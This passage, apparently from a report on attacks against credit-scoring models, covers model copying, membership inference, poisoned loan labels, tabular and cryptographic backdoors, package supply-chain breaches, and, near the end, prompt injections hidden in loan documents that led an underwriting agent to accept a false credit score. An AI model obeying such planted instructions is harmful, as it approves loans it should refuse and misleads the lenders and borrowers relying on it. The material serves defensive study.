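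On data about American criminal defendants, Khouna and colleagues copied forests of five trees with 74 queries on average. Forests of 100 trees had 14 times as many nodes but took 130 queries, because many trees repeat the same thresholds. The data had five features, three of them yes/no, so the thresholds divided it into a small number of regions. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of the number of thresholds on each feature, so ten thresholds on each of six features could require around a million queries.

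Banks rarely answer the queries this attack needs. The attacker must be able to get the nearest counterfactual inside any chosen box of input values, and Magara and colleagues point out that deployed explanation services seldom offer this. The attack also needs counterfactuals for approvals, while a lender explains only its refusals. The danger is greater for a lender that puts an explanation tool on its website, where anyone can submit invented applicants.

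### Does complexity protect against copying?

A linear scorecard is the easiest model to copy when the attacker sees probabilities, since 29 answers are enough and every method needs at least one per unknown. Beyond that, it is less clear which models are easier to copy. Magara and colleagues built an attack that does not use explanations and ran it with 1,000 queries on each model. The table shows how often the copies agreed with the originals on two of their data sets.

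| Model | Choosing among 17 crops | Recognising handwritten digits |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 91.6% | 86.1% |
| Single decision tree | 89.9% | 49.6% |
| Random forest | 91.3% | 73.4% |

On the digits, the single tree was much harder to copy than the forest, although it is the simpler model. This may be because a small error near the top of a copied tree sends many cases down the wrong path, while a forest averages such errors out, but the researchers did not test this explanation. On the crops, there was almost no difference between the three.

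The type of answer a model returns affects how easily it can be copied at least as much as the type of model does. Copying a linear model exactly took 2,050 queries on average when it returned only decisions. That is more than it took for a decision tree trained on German credit data that returned probabilities, and far more than for a 100-tree forest with ideal counterfactuals. A bank that replaces its scorecard with a forest and also starts offering precise counterfactuals could make its model easier to copy.

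### Changing one decision with yes-or-no answers

An applicant who wants a loan does not need a copy of the whole model. Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, designed an attack that changes a single decision and sees only the decisions themselves. It ranks the features with SHAP and then:

1. changes important features by random amounts, taking larger steps until the decision flips;
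2. halves the distance between the last unchanged case and the first flipped one until it is close to the boundary;
3. moves the features back towards their true values, one at a time, for as long as the decision stays flipped.

On credit card approval data, the attack succeeded on 97.4% of cases against logistic regression, 96.8% against TabPFN, and between 95.7% and 96.1% against the four tree models. It succeeded on 97.6% against RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuned on the task. Without fine-tuning, the figure was 100%, but that version of RoBERTa had classified only 53% of cases correctly before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose.

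These differences are too small to rank the models, and the high success rates are less alarming than they look. With no strict limit on the changes, an attacker can eventually change the model's decision on almost any application. The useful comparison would be how much the attacker had to alter applications to succeed against each model, which the results table does not include. An earlier attack on the same task, which Kazoom and colleagues list for comparison, succeeded on 59.5% of cases against logistic regression and 32.4% against a decision tree.

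The number of queries needed is also unclear. Kazoom and colleagues count iterations, with a limit of ten, and every model except the untuned RoBERTa used all ten on the credit data. But an iteration can involve several queries. By their formula, the last step alone takes up to K × d queries for K attempts on each of d features, or 280 queries for ten attempts on 28 features.

The SHAP ranking is a bigger problem because computing it usually requires many more outputs from the model, normally probabilities. A real applicant would therefore need a copy of the model first. Applicants could not submit hundreds of variations of one loan application, although criminals who probe a fraud model with small payments might come closer to that many queries.

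### Was this borrower in the data?

Membership inference relies on a model treating the records it learned from differently from new ones. The clearest sign is overfitting, the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new cases. The Luxembourg overdraft forest was right on 99% of its training data and 80% of its test data. An attacker who knows how someone's overdraft turned out can guess "in the data" whenever the forest gets that case right. If half of the people in question are in the data, the guess is correct for

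½ × 99% + ½ × 20% = 59.5%

of them, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A logistic regression with 23 parameters fitted to 120,000 loans has hardly any room to memorise individuals, so its accuracy is nearly the same on both groups and the trick gains almost nothing. At the other extreme, a fully grown tree can end in leaves that contain one borrower each, and its probability of 0% or 100% then simply repeats what that borrower did.

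Overfitting does not fully measure the risk, because a model can reveal that a few unusual people were in its training data without revealing this about the rest. A stronger method, the likelihood-ratio attack, tests one person at a time. The attacker collects similar records and trains many versions of the model on them, half with the target's record and half without. They measure each version's confidence in the target's true outcome and fit a bell curve to the values from each half. They then query the real model and check which curve fits its answer better.

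*A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) runs this attack on decision trees, random forests and XGBoost under many settings, but not on linear models or neural networks. The evidence on foundation models comes from separate studies that used other data. The claim that leakage rises from scorecards to trees to networks therefore rests mostly on the overfitting argument, and a bank would have to check it on its own loans. A forest with large leaves may well leak less than a badly tuned network.

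### Models that keep the records

Some models store training examples, so copying the model also copies some of its training data. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues attacked a kernel logistic regression, which scores a case by its similarity to stored training examples. They solved for those examples along with the weights and recovered recognisable images of the handwritten digits in the training set.

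A tabular foundation model has the same weakness in a different form. TabPFN's published weights contain no data on real borrowers, but to make each prediction the model needs the past loans that the bank supplies as examples, or a version of them that still reveals details. Someone who steals a working TabPFN system may therefore get thousands of customer records, compared with a few dozen numbers from a stolen scorecard. If an outside company hosts the model, the bank has already sent those records to that company.

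The predictions also leak information about who is in the examples. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) tested TabPFN in *TabPATE* on five small data sets, including one of 1,000 German loans. The table gives the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person in the examples above a random person outside them.

| What the attacker can do | Average of five data sets | German loans |
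|---|---|---|
| See decisions | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| See probabilities | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| See decisions and add false records | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| See probabilities and add 20 false records | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The false records are copies of the target's record with the wrong outcome. They influence the model easily if the true record is absent, and less if it is present and counteracts them. Adding them would require an insider or a successful attack on the bank's data, so the first two rows describe what an outsider could do. In another experiment on the German loans, the attack with probabilities had an AUC of about 0.76, so the 0.66 is not very precise.

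The effect weakens with more data. The AUC was 0.63 with 45,211 records from a bank's marketing campaign and 0.58 with 48,842 census records. Some individuals can still be badly exposed when the average exposure is low. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, examined each record in a maternal health dataset separately. For the most exposed records, an attacker who saw only predictions from TabPFN or its rival TabICL could tell with nearly 100% accuracy whether the record was among the examples given to the model.

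Capacity alone does not make a model leak, however. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) fine-tuned a large tabular model on sensitive data and tested whether its weights had memorised the records. When they trained it repeatedly on one task at a time with the same fixed examples, they found moderate traces of memorisation in eight of ten tasks, with an AUC of up to 0.67. The traces were strongest when there were only two possible outcomes, as in credit. When they trained a model of the same size under realistic conditions, with many data sets and changing examples, only one task still showed memorisation, and only after more rounds than developers normally use.

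### What it costs to hide a borrower

Differential privacy mathematically limits how much any one person's record can affect what a system releases, usually by adding random noise. Wahdany and colleagues divide the loans among several copies of TabPFN, which vote on how to label invented applicants. They add noise to the votes, and the bank then uses the invented applicants and their winning labels instead of real ones as its examples. In tests on the German loans, this reduced the success of the attack that uses probabilities to close to that of guessing.

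The privacy protection greatly reduced accuracy on the German loans. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of good borrowers and defaulters that the model classifies correctly, fell from 67.2% to 56.5% at best, even with a fairly loose privacy limit. Random guessing would score 50%. On the census records, with almost 50 times as much data, balanced accuracy stayed at 78%.

Alrawajfeh and colleagues built the noise into a new foundation model, PrivTab, which condenses the examples into a noisy summary and can then discard them. Under moderate or strict privacy limits, it predicted better on 33 data sets than logistic regressions and neural networks trained under the same limits. A neural network matched it only when the limit was loose. For a lender with only a thousand past loans, a plain scorecard may still be the cheaper way to protect its borrowers, even though it is the easiest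 model to copy.

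## Poisoned training data, hidden backdoors and compromised software

Besides copying a bank's model, an attacker can change it. Outsiders can do this most easily through the loan records the bank uses to train the next version.

### A year of good behaviour

Before a lender refits its model, it labels each old loan as good or bad, often by whether the borrower defaulted within a fixed period such as 12 months. Suppose a fraudster takes out the €8,000 car loan from the first section under an invented identity, pays 12 instalments of €199 and disappears. He has paid back €2,388 and kept €5,612. The bank set the label before he stopped paying, so the loan enters the training data as a good one, even though nobody has tampered with the bank's records.

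An outsider can do this only with loans that the bank grants. An employee who can edit the records, or a firm that supplies them, has no such limit and can mark old defaults as repaid at no cost. The bank's accuracy tests may not reveal this, because the loans it holds back for testing usually come from the same batch and contain the same kind of false labels.

### One weight and one leaf

Take 10,000 past loans. A broker brought in 1,000 of them, and 100 of those defaulted. Of the other 9,000 loans, 450 defaulted. If the scorecard has a single feature, whether the loan came through the broker, logistic regression gives that feature the weight

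ln(100/900) − ln(450/8,550) = 0.75

With this weight, the model puts the risk of default at 10% for the broker's clients and 5% for everyone else. Now suppose that 50 of the broker's 100 defaulters had kept paying until the bank labelled their loans. The records would show 50 defaults and 950 good loans, and the weight would be

ln(50/950) − ln(450/8,550) = 0

False labels on half a percent of the records remove the penalty for all of the broker's clients. The broker would need 1,000 extra loans that borrowers really repay to get the same effect, because 100 defaults in 2,000 loans is also 5%. However, a validator who compares the old and new weights will see one fall from 0.75 to 0 and can ask why.

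A tree lets the attacker target a narrower group of borrowers. Suppose that 8,000 of the loans went to people with low card utilisation, who default 5% of the time, and 2,000 to people with high utilisation, who default 20% of the time. The bank has accepted both groups so far, but in future it will refuse anyone whose estimated risk is above 15%. A thousand of the loans were for boats, and 20 of those went to people with high utilisation, four of whom defaulted. Boat buyers default at the same rate as other borrowers with the same utilisation.

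A fraud ring then takes out 60 boat loans in the names of people with high utilisation and keeps paying until the bank has labelled them as good loans. After a tree splits on utilisation, its high branch contains 80 boat loans, of which only four defaulted. If the bank allows leaves that small, the tree puts these loans in a separate leaf with a risk of 5%. Anyone with a nearly full credit card can then get a loan by writing "boat" on the form. The model still gives other borrowers with high utilisation a risk of 20%, so its predictions stay the same for nearly everybody.

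In a scorecard with the same two features, the 60 accounts have to move the weight for all boat loans, including the 980 to people with low utilisation. The estimated risk of a boat buyer with high utilisation falls only from 20% to about 16%, and the bank still refuses the loan. A bank that uses trees can make this attack harder by setting a larger minimum leaf size. If each leaf needs 500 loans, the ring has to open 480 accounts instead of 60.

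### Backdoors in loan data

The boat loans are a crude backdoor, with "boat" as the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) measures how well more careful triggers work. In its attack, called Tabdoor, the attacker can alter part of the training data but does not know which model the victim will train. He writes the trigger into some training records and usually changes their labels to the outcome he wants.

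They tried two kinds of trigger. The first is a value that exceeds the highest in the data by a tenth of the feature's range. It works well, but anyone who checks the data for outliers will find it. The second sets the three most important features to their most common values. Each value is ordinary by itself, but the researchers checked that no clean record had all three.

The attacks targeted three neural networks for tables (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer), and the tests were repeated on XGBoost and on DeepFM, another network. One of the data sets had 589,000 loans with 68 features, on which the clean models were right 66% to 67% of the time. In nearly every test, records with the trigger got the attacker's outcome close to 100% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary records hardly changed. The ordinary-looking trigger required altering up to 3% of the training data, or 3,000 records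 for a bank with 100,000 past loans. The conspicuous trigger required far less. On a data set about forest cover, 37 altered records were enough for TabNet.

XGBoost was no safer than the networks. Attacks on it succeeded 100% of the time with very low poisoning rates in most tests, including those on the loan data. Only DeepFM resisted a little on that data, with the ordinary-looking trigger working between 81% and 99% of the time in five runs at a 3% poisoning rate. *CatBack* (2025) reports clearly better results for its newer attack than for Tabdoor, especially on complex data.

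A variant that leaves the labels unchanged matters more for outsiders, who cannot edit a bank's labels. The attacker adds the trigger only to records that already have the outcome he wants, which for a lender means repaid loans. On the loan data, this worked but needed about twice the poisoning rate of the version with false labels. A fraud ring could therefore plant a backdoor by taking out loans that carry the trigger and repaying them in full, if it can afford enough of them.

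Pleiter and colleagues did not test a linear model, but the arithmetic of a scorecard limits what the ordinary-looking trigger could do. The score is a sum, so the combined effect of three common values can never exceed the sum of their separate effects. To approve everyone who has all three, the scorecard would need to give each value a much more generous weight, and it would then also approve many borrowers who have only one or two.

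The researchers also tried to catch the poisoned records. The best method, Spectral Signatures, looks at how the network represents each training record internally and flags those that stand apart. It separated poisoned from clean records in most cases, but mostly failed when the researchers chose the trigger from the most common values among records that already had the wanted outcome. It also requires the poisoned data, which a dishonest contractor would not hand over. A second method, Fine-Pruning, switches off neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data and then retrains the network briefly. On the forest data, it cut the trigger's success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% and lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.1%. But the defender cannot measure the trigger's success rate and must guess how many neurons to switch off.

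In *Security evaluation of Deep Neural Networks and Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, Kühlem, Mauthe and colleagues (2024), from the German insurer Debeka and two universities, compared the two model types on insurance data. They trained two models of each type to predict claims and detect fraud, and both types were clearly vulnerable. Backdoors could succeed with just a few added records, though this depended heavily on the data set. Small changes to finished applications also fooled both types.

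They were less worried about plain label flipping. A small share of wrong labels could badly damage a model's overall performance, but an attacker gains little from that for the effort. The same reasoning applies to credit, where a fraudster wants one loan approved and making the model worse for everybody does not reliably achieve that. General damage is more likely to be the aim of a saboteur or a side effect of careless record-keeping.

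### Which models lose most from wrong labels

In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) at the bank Morgan Stanley found in one large comparison that wrong labels did not harm the largest models most. They first studied how TabPFN turns example rows into a prediction, and found that it behaves roughly like a weighted vote in which the examples most similar to the new case count most. They then designed an attack that exploits this weakness by flipping the labels of the rows that lie closest on average to other rows, and so have the most influence on the vote.

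On 49 data sets, the attack lowered TabPFN's accuracy from 0.854 to 0.828 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. TabPFN, the larger model, lost 2.6 percentage points and XGBoost lost 4.6, although the researchers had aimed the attack at TabPFN.

They ran a wider comparison on 24 of the data sets. The table shows accuracy before the attack and how many points it falls when the attacker flips the labels of either the most central rows or those near the border between the classes.

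| Model | Accuracy before | Lost, central rows flipped | Lost, border rows flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 85.0% | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| XGBoost | 86.3% | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 88.2% | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 88.8% | 3.3 | 1.2 |

The small neural network lost the least accuracy from the first attack and the most from the second, so the models' ranking depends on which labels the attacker picks. The margins of error overlap for most models that are next to each other in the ranking. TabICLv2 was still the most accurate after either attack.

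Biloš and colleagues compared TabPFN with a simpler model, ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on large weights. The linear model lost less under all five attacks, between 0 and 4.3 points compared with 1.8 to 8.4 for TabPFN. One attack was designed to leave the linear model unaffected, so its result is weak evidence. The other four suggest that a linear model is harder to disturb, as one would expect when every weight depends on all the records.

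The losses therefore do not rise or fall steadily with model complexity, because boosted trees lost more accuracy from the central-row attack than both the small network and the much larger foundation models. The data sets cover many subjects, and the attacks only lower general accuracy, so the study does not rank the models by how easy they are to backdoor.

Poisoned data take effect faster in a foundation model than in the others, because someone who alters its stored example loans changes the next decision without a refit. Once the bank finds the bad rows, it can also remove their effect from the next decision by deleting them.

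### A contractor with a secret key

These attackers could only change data, but a firm that trains the model for the bank can do much more. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company, called Snoogle, to build a loan classifier. The classifier is as accurate as promised on loans that the bank held back for testing. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the classifier approves it. Snoogle can then sell this service to applicants.

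They give two ways to build such a classifier. The first works on any model and uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Snoogle adds a checker to the model. If the last digits of an application contain a valid signature of the rest, the checker returns the answer Snoogle wants, and otherwise the original model decides. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application that the altered model answers differently from the original. Seeing other doctored applications does not help it make a new one.

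This hides the backdoor from a bank that can only send in applications, but a bank that can read the code may notice the checker. The second construction holds up even then. It uses a type of network that multiplies the inputs by random numbers, takes cosines of the results, and fits a weighted sum of the cosines:

score(x) = a₁ cos(g₁·x + c₁) + a₂ cos(g₂·x + c₂) + …

Each g is a list of random numbers, one per feature, and g·x is the sum of each feature times its number. Only the weights a are fitted to the loans. Snoogle trains on the bank's real data by the standard method and tampers only with how the random numbers are drawn. It picks a secret change s and draws each g so that g·s is very close to half a turn (π), plus or minus whole turns. Because cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, adding s to an application reverses the sign of every term. If the bank approves scores above zero, an applicant who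 scored −0.4 now scores about +0.4 and gets the loan.

Even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers, the bank cannot tell this network from an honestly trained one in any reasonable time. The proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard. This problem is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and some modern encryption also relies on lattice problems being hard. A second version, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, assumes that it is hard to find a small group of mutually connected points hidden in a random graph.

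The stronger guarantee covers only those two simple types of network, not boosted trees or the deep networks that a bank would be more likely to buy. Even so, it undermines robustness tests, which a supervisor might want as evidence. If a training method produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool, and someone could plant an undetectable backdoor with that method, the backdoored classifier would pass every efficient robustness test, yet Snoogle could reverse any of its decisions. Withstanding the attacks from the Lending Club experiments is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust if the bank does not trust its maker.

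### Why a short scorecard leaves less room

Logistic regression does not need random numbers. For a given data set and settings, it has one best set of weights, as long as no feature merely repeats the others. A bank that receives a scorecard from a contractor can fit its own on the same loans and should get the same weights, apart from rounding. The contractor therefore has no freedom to choose weights that hide a backdoor. A model with 23 weights is also too small to contain a signature checker, and the bank can calculate how much any change to an application could add to the score.

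This holds only if the bank inspects everything between the form and the decision. A contractor could put the checker in the program that calculates the repayment ratio, or wrap it around the finished scorecard. The first construction works on any model, and using a simple formula does not protect against it if the formula sits inside a large piece of unread vendor software. Refitting does not help against poisoned data either, because refitting on the same data would give the same wrong weights.

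### Getting rid of a backdoor nobody can find

Goldwasser and Kim's team considered three countermeasures in 2022, and each has a weakness. In one, the bank supplies the random numbers used in training and demands a mathematical proof that the contractor followed the agreed method. Producing the proof takes considerably more computing than the training. This countermeasure also helps only if the bank is renting computing power and can specify the method, but many banks hire a contractor because they lack the expertise to specify it.

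The bank could also train the delivered model a little further to try to break the backdoor, but the team showed that signature backdoors can survive this. Finally, the bank could add random noise to each application before scoring it. That works if the bank knows how large the secret change can be, but a contractor who knows the amount of noise can plan for a larger change.

A later paper has a cleverer idea, which is to remove the backdoor without looking for it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, never ask the model about the application itself. They ask about random ones and work out the answer from those. The toy scorecard can serve as an example. The applicant has an income of €40,000 and a utilisation of 0.6. The bank picks two random applicants, one with €50,000 and 0.5 and the other with €30,000 and 0.4. It adds their features together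 and subtracts those of the real applicant, which gives a third made-up person with €40,000 and 0.3. If the model is nearly linear, then

score(real) = score(first) + score(second) − score(third) = 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6

Random numbers scramble any trigger hidden in the real application, so the trigger never reaches the model. The model may still be wrong about an occasional made-up applicant, so the bank repeats the process many times and combines the answers. The method does not require access to the model's weights.

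The proofs cover only cases where the true outcomes are close to a linear or polynomial function of the features, or to a simple yes/no rule such as a shallow decision tree. In those cases, a bank could usually train a simple model that does nearly as well. The defence is worth using only if it takes fewer resources than training from scratch, and it saves little for a lender with plenty of data on past loans. It gives no guarantee for the complicated patterns that would make a bank want a deep network.

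Backdoors that enter only through poisoned labels are easier to deal with. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor cannot be both effective and impossible to reconstruct. For the attack to work, the model must learn the trigger rule from the poisoned examples through ordinary training. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models, no version of the backdoor was both effective and impossible for the defender to reconstruct.

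For this kind of reconstruction, a bank needs access to the model's weights and enough applications that it knows contain the trigger. It will normally have those applications only after a wave of defaults. The method can work against the fraud ring with the boat loans, but not against Snoogle, because Snoogle planted its backdoor through random numbers instead of labels.

### Software that comes with the model

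A scorecard can be a table in the bank's own database, but the libraries, chip drivers and model files behind a deep network mostly come from other firms or volunteers. Some model file formats can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file. An attacker who puts a doctored file in a public model collection can therefore run a program on the bank's computer when the bank opens the file, before the model makes any predictions.

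Attacks on this software happened repeatedly in 2026. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two tampered versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. LiteLLM is a library that passes requests to different companies' language models, and it had more than 95 million downloads a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise*. The attackers could publish the tampered versions because an access token had leaked through an earlier breach of Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

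The malicious code collected passwords and keys, including those for databases and cloud accounts. In the second version, it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that did not use LiteLLM, so a logistic regression written in Python would have been no safer there than a neural network. An attacker with the database password could also change the labels of old loans before the model was next refitted.

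PyPI removed both versions, and security experts told affected organisations to assume their passwords had leaked and to replace them all. In October attackers got into LiteLLM again, this time using stolen login tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub to publish and approve tampered packages (Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*).

LiteLLM has little to do with ordinary credit scoring, but PyTorch Lightning is more relevant because developers use it to train neural networks. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* describes how attackers took over the publisher's account and on 30 April released two versions that stole developers' credentials. A bank that trains a deep fraud model may well have this library, while a bank that only fits a scorecard has no use for it.

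The number of packages a bank installs is therefore a better guide to this risk than the number of parameters in its model. Models with more parameters tend to need more packages, which gives some support to the Banco de España economists' view that heavier computing brings more cyber exposure. But a bank can reduce the packages without giving up the model, for example by training on a separate machine and moving only the trained parameters to the machine that makes decisions. Verifying where each package came from also helps, although checking the publisher's identity would not by itself have stopped attackers who had taken over the publisher's account.

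AI has made ordinary break-ins easier without changing them much. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that attacks with autonomous AI tools had risen noticeably since September. The attackers used no new weaknesses, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. They found systems that were open to the internet, tried lists of easily guessed passwords, and misused the interfaces through which programs request data. In minutes, the tools carry out attacks that might otherwise never have happened, because no human attacker would have bothered to look for the openings.

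The agency's annual report for the year to August 2026 describes attacks with AI as "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute", according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: a flaw in a public-facing application, a phishing message, the misuse of a valid account or a weakness in remote access. The agency also expects AI to expand existing tactics more than to find new vulnerabilities (Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*).

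That assessment is milder than the one behind the ECB's letter of July 2026, but the NCSC was reporting what attackers had done, while the ECB was asking banks to prepare for what attackers could do next.

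## Loan descriptions and documents read by language models

Most of the attacks so far changed numbers, such as an income or a card balance. Some lenders also use text, including the borrower's explanation of why she wants the money. She chooses every word and can say the same thing in a huge number of ways.

### A million ways to ask for a car loan

An applicant might write, "I need a loan to buy a reliable used car for my new job." If ten words in a description each have three acceptable substitutes, the description can be written in 4¹⁰, or about a million, ways with the same meaning.

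A scorecard gives all these versions the same points. A clerk or a drop-down menu first turns the sentence into a category, such as "car purchase", and each category has a fixed number of points. With ten categories, the text can affect the score in only ten ways, and a validator can check them all. An applicant who wants more points has to claim a different purpose, and the bank can check that claim by asking for an invoice.

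A transformer that reads the text of a loan description can give each wording a different score. It turns every word or word fragment into a list of numbers, updates each list over many layers according to the surrounding words, and computes a default risk from the result. An attacker who sees the scores can find which words matter most, try substitutes for them, and keep those that lower the predicted risk.

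Language models make the rewording easy. In *Battle of Transformers*, Leippold and Turetken (2024) used GPT-4o to write varied rewordings of financial text that fool models for judging its tone, and measured how closely each kept the original meaning. Their attack needed white-box access, which an ordinary borrower lacks, but she could try a transfer attack built on a model trained on public loan data.

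### Small edits and mispriced loans

In *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring* (*European Journal of Operational Research*, 2026), Schwab and Kriebel tested such attacks on loan descriptions from peer-to-peer lending, in which private investors fund borrowers online. They found that small edits can substantially change a transformer's output while keeping the meaning of a description. This distorts risk estimates and leads to mispriced loans, which can hurt both lenders and borrowers.

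Lenders and borrowers can both lose money when a model misjudges default risk from a loan description. Suppose a lender makes a one-year loan of €8,000 and would lose 60% of it in a default. The expected loss is €480 at a default risk of 10% and €240 at 5%. If a borrower with a 10% risk rewords her description so that the model estimates 5%, the lender charges her €240 too little. If an honest borrower with a 5% risk happens to write in a way that the model rates at 10%, she pays €240 too much.

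A language model's sensitivity to wording can also harm honest borrowers who are not trying to manipulate it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a general-purpose language model that judged two versions of an application for $3,064 from someone with a credit score of 584. The financial details were the same, but the model approved the version in flawless English and rejected the one with frequent grammatical errors, giving the low credit score as its reason. A single example cannot show how often this happens.

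One of the two defences Schwab and Kriebel tried was adversarial training on edited descriptions, which made the models more robust without reducing their predictive performance. That is a better result than some of the tabular networks achieved on the Lending Club loans. As with the overdraft forest, the protection may not extend to kinds of edit missing from the training data. In Schwab and Kriebel's economic analysis, the more robust models reduced mispricing and left all parties better off.

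### Topics instead of words

The other defence replaces the raw text with topics. A topic model groups the words in a large set of descriptions into topics, which are lists of words that tend to occur together. Each description then becomes a set of topic shares, such as 70% "car", 20% "work" and 10% "family", and the credit model receives only these shares. Replacing "buy" with "purchase" should barely change the shares, because both words tend to appear in the same descriptions. Schwab and Kriebel found topics more stable than the transformer's representation of the text and easier to interpret.

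If the bank puts the shares into a scorecard, it can also calculate the worst case. With shares s₁, s₂, … that add up to 1, the text contributes

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …

to the score, and this sum always lies between the smallest weight and the largest. If the weights run from −0.1 to 0.2, no description can add more than 0.3 compared with any other. The applicant in the toy scorecard who was 0.4 short could not write her way to a loan. This simple bound does not carry over to a tree ensemble, whose score moves in steps.

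*EvaLDA* (2020) describes evasion attacks on latent Dirichlet allocation, the standard topic model, so an attacker who knows the model may be able to deliberately shift the topic shares. Topics also don't help against an applicant who lies about the purpose of the loan.

Using topics probably also reduces accuracy somewhat. Kriebel and Stitz (2022), in *Credit default prediction from user-generated text in peer-to-peer lending using deep learning*, compared several ways of using borrowers' texts from Lending Club. Deep learning outperformed the others in almost all cases, though topic models still extracted substantial information about credit risk.

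### What the text is worth

Kriebel and Stitz found that even short descriptions improved default predictions significantly. The six network designs they tested mostly performed similarly, and a simple network that averages the numbers representing the words did about as well as the transformers BERT and RoBERTa. A bank could therefore start with a smaller model, though that model would not necessarily be harder to fool.

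In *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and Arroyo used BERT to turn each loan description into a risk score. Adding the score to an ordinary credit model improved the model's AUC and changed how it used its other inputs, in ways that depended on the purpose of the loan. Rewording a description could therefore change how much weight the model gives to income or debt, which would make the effect of the rewording harder for a validator to isolate.

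Using a language model for the whole prediction is less convincing so far. The final version of one such model, *LendNova* (2026), had an AUC 3.63% below the industry baseline. Its main attraction is lower cost, because a lender would buy fewer ready-made features from credit bureaus.

Text may also lose some of its predictive value once borrowers know that lenders use it. Early studies used spelling errors, the length of the description and emotional words to predict default, according to *Multimodal Insights into Credit Risk Modelling* (2026). Borrowers can now use a chatbot to change all three in seconds, which doesn't make them any more likely to repay.

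The exposure is smaller when bank staff write the text. Lenders to small firms often lack the data they have on consumers, so they ask a loan officer to write an assessment (Stevenson, Mues and Bravo, 2021, *The value of text for small business default prediction*). The firm can still mislead the officer but cannot choose the officer's words. At Erste Bank in Austria, account managers prepare the files for company loans. A prototype uses a language model to check these files against the bank's lending policy. On 11 real applications, it found 11 of 13 known policy exceptions, plus some that reviewers had missed (Voboril, 2026, *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*). It also raised false alarms, and the bank's staff would still review the files. Voboril did not test it against attacks.

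### Documents that give orders

A large language model that processes a loan file receives the bank's instructions and the applicant's documents as one stream of text, and must distinguish the instructions from the rest. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by putting text into a document, often where a person will not see it, that the model treats as an instruction. A scorecard has no equivalent weakness, because it multiplies the number in the income field by a weight, and a sentence in that field would only cause an error.

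The ECB's 13 banks did not use generative AI to score borrowers, but some firms have begun to use language-model agents alongside mortgage officers, according to *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026). These agents make many mistakes even when nobody attacks them. The best commercial models scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds.

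In *PIBench*, Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber (2026) tested prompt injection in loan underwriting. They work at Taktile, whose own defence was part of the test. Taktile's experts wrote 53 attacks and placed them in messages, form fields, file names, uploaded documents and data from other systems. An agent passed if it still rated the applicant as high risk, did not approve the loan and leaked no personal data. Taktile's defence, tagging, marks everything the bank did not write and tells the model to treat it as data.

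| Attacks that the agents resisted | Without tagging | With tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 models | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weakest without tagging | 72.7% | 91.8% |
| Crude attacks | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| Sophisticated attacks | 90.5% | 95.7% |
| Attacks inside uploaded documents | 92.6% | 96.7% |

In one case, a bank statement contained a hidden note that gave a false credit score. Without tagging, Gemini 2.5 Flash treated the note as true and recommended approval, but with tagging it ignored the note and recommended refusal. Tagging caused no false alarms on 25 harmless applications with suspicious-looking wording, such as a company name containing "Override".

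Without tagging, five of the 16 models resisted every attack. But the experts wrote the attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could adapt them after each failure. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), a study of résumé screening, found that defensive instructions in the prompt brought modest gains and did little against the strongest attacks.

Roelofs and colleagues estimate that a lender with 50,000 applications a year, averaging $250,000 each, would lose $8–20 million if prompt injections flipped 1% of its decisions. There are probably far too few attackers at present to flip that many. About 1% of résumés in a large collection contained injections, although the number rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025 (Duke University's *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*). If 1% of loan applications also contained them, and 6.8% of those attacks worked,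 the lender would wrongly approve about 34 loans a year. With the same assumptions about defaults, it would lose roughly $0.5–1.3 million.

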